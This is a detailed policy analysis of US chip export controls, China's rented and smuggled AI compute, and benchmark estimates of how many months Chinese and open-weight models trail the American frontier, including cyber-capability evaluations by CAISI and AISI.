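The upper figure is an estimate of the total computing power available to rent. King starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what cloud companies had set aside for American frontier laboratories leaves 11 million, and a closer look at smaller buyers lowers the total to 9 million. China would reach that figure only if it rented every remaining chip.

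The lower figure is based on Chinese rentals known from investigative reporting, press releases and earnings calls. King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. ChinaTalk also started with known projects, but gave each one a range of possible sizes and added an allowance for undiscovered deals.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | Rentals known from public sources |
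| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | Known projects plus an allowance for undiscovered ones |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | All cloud capacity not reserved for American frontier laboratories |

The cost rules out the upper bound. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to its 15,000 B200s in Japan, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 9 million would cost $288 billion. Spread over five years, that is $58 billion a year, close to the $70 billion that Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest in total in 2026. Renting 670,000 would cost about $21 billion over the life of the contracts, which those firms could easily afford. ChinaTalk's range therefore seems the most reasonable of the three, though its allowance for undiscovered deals is a guess.

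The uncertainty persists because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. King was not aware of any provider that gave the figure to the US government either.

One of ByteDance's deals came to light because the British cloud company Nscale wanted to sell shares in the United States and had to file documents about its business. A supporting document named a customer called Spring, a Singapore company that supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The filings did not mention ByteDance directly, but Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and that the arrangement gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. If Nscale had stayed private, the deal might never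 have become public. ChinaTalk thinks small cloud companies like Nscale are the least understood part of the market.

Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, since the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building during training, and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and receive results. Distance matters more for answering users' questions quickly, and Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance. A company can avoid both problems by training a model abroad and running it in China.

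Counting rented chips considerably raises the estimate of China's total. ChinaTalk adds its estimate of rented chips to the legal, smuggled and Chinese-made ones and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a seventh of the world total. The official Chinese figures cover only what is in China. A colleague separately estimated demand from the computing power that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also got 2.8 million. But ChinaTalk describes the second estimate as mostly guesswork and says that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

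Chinese firms can also lose rented compute more easily than chips they hold in China. Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before BIS acted, imposing a "51% non-Chinese quota" on its overseas cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Rhodium Group projects that American computing power in 2027 would be six times what Chinese firms could use, or 12 times if Washington effectively stopped remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. This implies that about half of the computing power Rhodium expects China to have in 2027 depends on these three routes.

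### Megaspeed and what regulators could see

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. The company, founded in 2023, equipped data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Selling that capacity was legal in principle before November 2026. Investigators are examining whether some of the chips went to China.

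Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, so the company has a large influence on Epoch's smuggling estimate. They could be in China, in storage, at sites Nvidia didn't visit, or uncounted because of poor records. Epoch allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

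Megaspeed said on 15 November 2026 that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. No public evidence yet shows where the missing chips are.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia contacted BIS. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list. A listing means that officials consider a company a risk, not that a court has found it broke the law.

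The delay was partly a policy choice, since some officials wanted to act sooner, but BIS also seems to have lacked basic information. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, which they had been doing for years. In Megaspeed's case, the best public evidence of a shortfall came from comparing import records with Nvidia's catalogue, and even that comparison couldn't show where the chips had gone.

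Cases like this can also distort the totals. If the missing 50,000 processors are in a data centre outside China and rented to Chinese customers, an analyst who adds smuggled and rented chips together could count them twice. The new rule may reduce this problem, because data centres that want to keep large Chinese customers must now apply for licences and investigate who owns those customers. BIS should have its first systematic information about overseas rentals by the February deadline, but outsiders will benefit only if the agency publishes some of it.

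## What US chip controls have done to the gap

Cutting off Chinese developers' access to rented chips will widen the capability gap only if a lack of chips is holding them back. Supporters of export controls think it is, citing the developers' complaints and delayed models. Critics reply that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that Washington loses leverage once Chinese companies no longer need American ones. Both could be right, since a shortage may hurt Chinese AI developers this year but help Chinese chipmakers over the next five. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, describes the dispute as one about timelines and predictions.

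### What more chips would buy

Developers need chips to train models, run experiments and serve users. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that such runs could need millions by 2030. China has many times 25,000 chips, more than enough for a training run of GPT-4's size, but it is difficult for one company to gather enough of them in one place and commit them for months to a model that may perform poorly.

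The bigger loss may be the experiments that laboratories can't run. Researchers test ideas on small models and drop most of them before a large training run, so a laboratory with a fifth of the chips can test roughly a fifth as many ideas.

Serving users competes with both. Caixin reported that people using DeepSeek's website and app faced limits on their conversations from 15 November 2026. A shortage in China matters less for users abroad, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

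Having more chips does not directly give a laboratory better methods. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 included several changes that made it much cheaper to train and run. More efficient methods multiply what a laboratory can do with its chips, and DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory with ten times the chips could get the same proportional gain. Efficiency therefore helps the follower stay competitive, but it narrows the gap only if the leader is slow to copy the methods or already has something as good. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how people used V3's success to argue that the controls rested on a false assumption, but that argument goes too far.

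### The evidence that scarcity hurts

In July, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang, who was seeking money for chips, had said China trails the United States by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent.

In November, Tencent said that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba said the same month that its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace only in 2028. Wei Sun of the market research firm Counterpoint blamed American chip curbs for the slowdown, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The companies' admissions are more believable than a founder's pitch because shareholders dislike such news.

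Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Going from six months to 12 would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. If each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months, and its worst lag, just before a release, by six. Moonshot has an interest in the issue, and its forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened.

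Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. That is only two months more than the figure Yusuf Mahmood gave Congress in April.

The new rental rule cannot explain all of these delays. DeepSeek's limits began the day before BIS released the rule, and Caixin was already describing a slowdown in new models two days later. A flagship model takes months to prepare, so a delay announced in November more likely reflects a longer shortage, or fear of a future one.

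Tighter limits on distillation are a second possible cause. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 both to the rule and to tighter blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the government and the American developers clamping down at the same time. If a developer loses access to rented chips and a rival's outputs in the same month, we can't tell from a model's delay which loss mattered more.

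### Do controls build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang argued the opposite to two House committees on 1 December 2026. He said that keeping American suppliers out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and set standards, and warned against repeating the "mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In 2025 he had valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said export restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors.

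Two days after the House interview, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, and that open models matter to America's freedom to innovate. The second point concedes much of his opponents' case. If it matters that America has more of the best chips, then compute matters, and the disagreement is about how much of it to sell. Global Times (2026) made a similar observation from Beijing's side in an editorial, *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss*, calling his aims broadly consistent with those of the lawmakers attacking him. It also said the row would not affect China's accelerating progress, which is hard to reconcile with what Tencent and Alibaba had said publicly a few weeks earlier.

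The market share figures support Huang. According to figures Chan cites, Nvidia had 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, and Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it in 2025, about half of them Huawei's. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one or two years.

But a larger share of a restricted market doesn't necessarily mean more compute. Huawei's output is already below 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and Epoch AI expects it to be perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei is also short of production capacity and already sells everything it can make, so shutting out a competitor does little for its output this year, though higher prices and loyal customers could pay for more factories later.

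Chan thinks the near-term bottleneck is advanced manufacturing, which the US restricts through separate controls on chipmaking machines. Huang's complaint is about chips, so the US could accept it and allow more chip sales to China while still blocking sales of the machines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to block both.

The controls probably accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, but no one has a good estimate of by how much. The drive began before the controls. China's two largest contract chipmakers date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 Beijing set out to lead every major segment of the industry by 2030. Chan knows this history and still argues that American restrictions, starting with the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear".

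Huang also argues that selling chips to China gives the United States leverage by keeping China dependent on American suppliers, a claim that events in 2026 partly tested. Washington licensed sales of the H200, but in the quarter to 26 July these made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling everything the licences allowed. American suppliers can't keep China dependent if Beijing limits what its companies may buy. Huang could answer that earlier US controls made Beijing wary, and that the licences came too late.

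Chinese companies did become dependent in one area, renting chips. The US government is now using that dependence against them, so Huang is right that it can be a source of pressure. He is probably also right that customers who lose access will try not to need it again.

### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them, and no comparable country had the same laboratories but no controls.

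For much of the period, sales of the H800, stockpiled memory, smuggling and rented compute weakened the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. China rents a quarter of the compute it uses, according to Institute for Progress research cited in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). If Chinese models kept up in those years, compute may matter less than supporters of the controls think, or Chinese developers may have had more of it than the controls were meant to allow.

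Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend on chips. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would have bought fewer chips than the Americans even without the controls. China spends about a fifth as much as the United States on AI infrastructure, which alone would suggest a compute gap of around five to one. Rhodium Group projects a gap of six to one for 2027 if Washington doesn't enforce the controls more strictly, so on this crude comparison money explains most of the gap. The comparison may well understate the effect of the controls, because companies spend less on data centres when they can't get the chips to fill them, and investors give less to companies without chips.

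Not every efficiency gain required a chip shortage, since cheap models also attract customers. If the shortage did cause some of the gains, the controls partly undid their own effect. Those gains would outlast the shortage, which would be a problem for people who want the controls to secure a lasting lead.

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports critics' complaint that the restrictions lack "clearly defined or measurable security gains". The costs are easier to list and measure, but they are not necessarily larger than the gains. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* mentions compliance costs and market share that American companies may lose to foreign suppliers.

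The controls have probably slowed Chinese laboratories. The developers' complaints come from companies with different interests, and they fit what is known about how laboratories use chips. The size of the effect is much less certain. The gap still narrowed between 2023 and early 2026, though it might have closed completely without the controls.

### Rhodium Group's two futures

In a note of 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group considers how all the compute installed in the United States might compare in future with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent, under two American policies. It does not address what would have happened without the chip controls.

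In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. The gap peaks in 2027, when America has seven times China's compute, and then shrinks. In the strict scenario, the US government effectively stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the 2027 gap from six times to 12 times. The gap after 2027 depends heavily on how many chips China can make. The percentages in the table invert these ratios to give China's compute as a share of America's.

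| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

By 2030, American policy and Chinese chip output matter about equally. Strong output raises China's compute by 13 or 14 percentage points of the American total under either policy, and a deal raises it by about the same amount whether output is strong or weak. The ratios of American to Chinese compute make output look far more important under strict enforcement, where strong output lowers the ratio from 17 to 5, than under a deal, where the ratio falls from 5 to 3. In 2027, policy accounts for nearly all the difference, because new factories take longer to build. These calculations use rounded ratios and assume that American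 compute is the same in every case, so the close match between the two effects is partly luck.

The table can also be used to test Huang's argument. If he is completely right, strict controls cause strong Chinese output and a deal would keep it weak. The figures to compare are then the bottom right and the top middle, and both are five times. So by Rhodium's numbers, even if Huang is right, strict controls would leave America no worse off in 2030 than a deal would, and considerably better off in 2027. If Chinese output doesn't depend on American policy, the advantage of strict controls is larger.

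Huang could still argue that the two outcomes differ, even though the figure is five in both. After a deal, much of China's compute would sit in American companies' data centres, where Washington could cut it off. After strict controls, China would own nearly all of its compute and would have an industry that could keep growing beyond 2030. His case is therefore stronger as an argument about who controls the chips than about the size of the gap.

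In the strong-output case, the gap would narrow from 12 times to five in three years, which would require China's compute to grow by a factor 2.4 times as large as America's. If American compute grew tenfold, China would need 24-fold growth, mostly with chips it made itself. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is, if anything, lower than the weak case. Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before, but exceeding the forecast by this much would probably require solving both the memory problem and the shortage of advanced lithography machines.

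Strict enforcement is also a lot to assume. The bill to regulate renting itself passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January but hasn't passed the Senate. A Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note. China's Ministry of State Security has made it a national priority to get round the controls, according to the commentary on ChinaTechNews. Rhodium Group expects an outcome between the two scenarios.

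Other estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about exports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that in 2026 the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI compute as China if exports and smuggling both stopped. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its B300 chip, the ratio would fall below four. If every American supplier could sell comparable chips there, China would acquire 1.1 times as much as the United States. These ratios vary much more than Rhodium's because they cover only one year's new chips, while Rhodium's include everything already installed. Feith compares single chips instead, and says Nvidia's best is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, a figure unrelated to Rhodium's 17.

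### AI that helps to build its successors

The value of a larger compute gap depends on what a lead of some months is worth, which depends partly on recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group describes a spectrum that runs from laboratories using AI to write code and run their chips more efficiently, as they have for years, to what it calls full self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human help. Rhodium judges that full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be getting close.

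A hypothetical example shows why people disagree about whether a lead could become permanent. Suppose an American laboratory's models begin to make its research go three times as fast, and a Chinese laboratory reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months, the American laboratory makes progress that would have taken 21 months at the old speed. If the Chinese laboratory then also triples its speed, it stays seven months behind, but the gap in ability is three times as large as before. If it has too few chips and only doubles its speed, the gap grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. A shortage of chips could cause this difference because AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. The lead becomes permanent only if the follower can't copy the leader's methods and the speed-up doesn't run into some other limit.

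Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that AI capable of full self-improvement is months away, so Washington has little time to use its advantage in compute. For safety reasons, Anthropic also wants limits on how fast developers push the frontier, but it says America can slow down only if China does too. On this view, a lead is useful partly because it allows time for caution, since a laboratory that is seven months ahead can pause for a while without losing first place.

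Huang and others in the industry see self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. The history so far mildly supports their view, since laboratories were already using AI in their research while Chinese developers narrowed the gap. But those tools were much weaker than a model that could do a researcher's whole job, so the past is a poor guide to what such a model would do. Neither side has direct evidence about full self-improvement, because no one has achieved it.

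Rhodium's figures for 2027 matter most to someone who expects a decisive advantage within two years. In that year, strict enforcement gives America 12 times China's compute instead of seven times. The figures for 2030 and later matter more to someone who expects gradual effects, as does the risk of helping China's chip industry grow.

### What would tell the claims apart by the end of 2028

If many restricted chips still reach China, the gap doesn't show what well-enforced controls would do. In trade statistics for 2026, servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of roughly $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that many contained AI chips. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If enforcement works, the number and average value of the servers reaching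 China from Malaysia and Indonesia should fall sharply during 2027.

If compute is the main constraint, companies that relied on renting, such as Moonshot, should release models less often after the February 2027 deadline for rental licences, while companies with plenty of chips in China should keep their pace. If all of them slow down, the blocks on distillation become a more likely cause. If rentals and smuggling have stopped but none of the companies has slowed by the middle of 2028, supporters of the controls will have overestimated how much compute matters.

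Huang's claim will take longer to test. It would gain support if Huawei's computing output rose well above 4% of Nvidia's by 2028 instead of falling towards 1%, and if a Chinese laboratory trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. Even then, it would be hard to prove that the controls were responsible. Beijing's response to American offers would help to settle that question. If Washington keeps licensing chips and Beijing keeps rejecting them, selling more would probably not have preserved China's dependence on American chips.

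If the capability gap widened while the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed about the same, that would suggest self-improvement, with the leader's models contributing to progress that chips alone don't explain. If American laboratories hand over most of their research to AI and Chinese models still stay the same distance behind, a lead of a few months will matter much less than Anthropic fears.

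## How far behind the best Chinese models are

Tests published in 2026 put the best Chinese models two to ten months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. For example, DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026 with figures that put it about two months behind, but tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates AI models for the US government, put it about eight months behind.

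### How scores become months

To measure the gap in months, analysts put American and Chinese models on one scale, usually by combining their scores on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). They then find when an American model first reached the best Chinese score.

Epoch AI's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Models are rarely tested on all the same benchmarks, so a plain average would score those tested on the hardest ones too low. Epoch instead uses all the results together to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

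These scores are enough to work out the gap at the end of 2025. They come from the table Epoch AI published with its comparison of the two countries.

| Model | Country | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first version) | United States | March 2025 | 144.03 |
| o3 | United States | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 145.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 18 November 2025 | 153.99 |
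| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 1 December 2025 | 144.60 |

The best Chinese score is Qwen3-Max's 145.28. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By that rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Qwen3-Max, but OpenAI's o3 scored 1.48 points higher, so American models had been ahead of Qwen3-Max's score since 16 April, about eight and a half months before 31 December.

If Epoch had treated scores within two points as equal, rather than one, o3 would have counted as matched and the gap would have been two or three months shorter. The scores are also uncertain, with a range of about 140 to 153 for Qwen3-Max.

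Epoch repeats the calculation for every day since 2023. Up to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

A gap in months can change sharply even when the gap in ability hardly changes. At the end of 2025, the best American model was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by a similar average of 8 points since January, but by only four months. OpenAI took eight months to improve by about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

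These figures can all be right because American scores rise in steps. When a Chinese model just passes a score where American models had been stuck for months, its measured lag shrinks by all of those months at once. The 2026 comparison is also between open-weight and closed models rather than between countries, though Epoch notes that the two gaps look similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

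### Three months in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap, and one of the shortest. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to keep one scale over time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 now leads with 368.

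The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November. It then grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time. The gap is therefore always smallest on release day, and a figure like Epoch's, which averages over every day, will be larger even for the same models. Kimi K3, the previous version, was 95 days behind when its parameters came out, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

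A comparison of open-weight models leaves out China's closed ones. According to Stanford's AI Index, the best American model on Arena in March 2026 was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model and 3.3% ahead of the best open model, so the best Chinese model was a closed one, from ByteDance. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, the gap between the countries on the same test is at most as long as the open-weight gap, and may be a little shorter. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so an American open-weight model wouldn't have changed Raschka's result.

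Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 4.4 months, by a different route. It uses data from METR, an American evaluator that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. The best closed models have doubled that length every 5.5 months, and their tasks are 1.74 times as long as those of the best open-weight models. At that pace they would have needed 4.4 months to pull so far ahead:

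2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

In late November, Ahmed thought the best Chinese models could fall to nine months behind. Raschka's figures don't show that yet, but they could hardly show it within three weeks of the new rental rule, because Moonshot had finished Kimi K3.1 Pro before the rule existed.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Zhipu

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test.

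| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 |
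| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 71% | 39 |

V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three, so the eight-month figure depends heavily on those three. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps it private. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are visual puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI built the third benchmark from 285 difficult hacking challenges and estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of them.

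CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five domains equal weight. It then converts the abilities into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

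By DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were two months old. DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's can both be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and the model did worse on several that DeepSeek left out. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one science test.

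CAISI tested two more Chinese models in the summer. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the gap six months. The gap for V4 Pro was eight months, but the benchmarks for GLM-5.2 didn't include ARC-AGI-2, one of the three on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, a private test, where it scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

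Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### What the AI Index's 2.7% measures

The gap of 2.7% in the 2026 AI Index comes from Arena's public votes. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the two scores. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The article doesn't say how Stanford got the percentage, but dividing one score by the other gives the right number:

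1,503 ÷ 1,464 ≈ 1.027

That percentage has no fixed meaning, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, all its predictions about who would win a vote would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The chess formula uses only the 39-point difference to give the stronger model's expected share of the votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

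By the same formula, the American lead in May 2023 would have meant an expected vote share of about 85%. Chinese models have therefore closed much of the gap in voters' preferences, and the expected vote shares show this much better than the percentage does. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those gaps are differences on ordinary benchmarks, so the comparison mixes two units.

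*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. Stanford's 2.7% for March, Bloomberg's 6% for June and China Daily's 3% for October don't show a trend, because percentages on different scales can't be compared. Bloomberg's fall from 9% to 6% in a month is more meaningful, if Bloomberg used the same method both times.

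### Cybersecurity

Several teams have measured the gap in cybersecurity, the best-studied single field. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the same model and put the gap at four to seven months. It had previously estimated a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

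AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains where the range comes from. The shorter gap comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The longer one comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attack the weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking knowledge or can't keep a long plan going.

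AISI's range may no longer hold. In April 2026, two American models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar ones.

Tests of the next two Chinese models suggest they hadn't repeated it by late summer. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. On average, it reached step 17 of the simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also asked the models to write working attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models ran code of their choice,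 the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would find those models less helpful for hacking than the institutes did. They also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark and called the assessment preliminary.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August. In October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index but was still six to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Zhipu's own results put GLM-5.3 ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark that tests how well models find known flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. But Zhipu's results also put it behind both models on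 the benchmark of working attacks that CAISI had used. Finding a known flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, so tests of working attacks are probably a better measure of the danger a model poses.

A model six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders need to know whether a freely available model can do this at all, which they can't learn from the gap in months.

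### Why the results differ

The different results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis' main index | 2.2 |
| AISI's 70 cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI's five domains | About 8 |

The second row comes from yaroslavvb's personal site *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches each open-weight model to the earliest closed model with the same score. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports scores of 52 for V4 Pro and 60 for GPT-5.5.

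The measured gap seems to depend most on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Developers can train a model on questions similar to those in a public benchmark, deliberately or not, and the questions and answers themselves often end up in training data. American developers can do this too, so the larger gap on private tests suggests that Chinese models gain more from it. But private benchmarks also tend to be newer and harder, which would favour the strongest models even without any such training.

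The current gap is probably about three or four months for familiar work that resembles the public tests. For difficult work that is new to the model, six to eight months is a better guess, though the evidence for that is a little older and covers fewer models.

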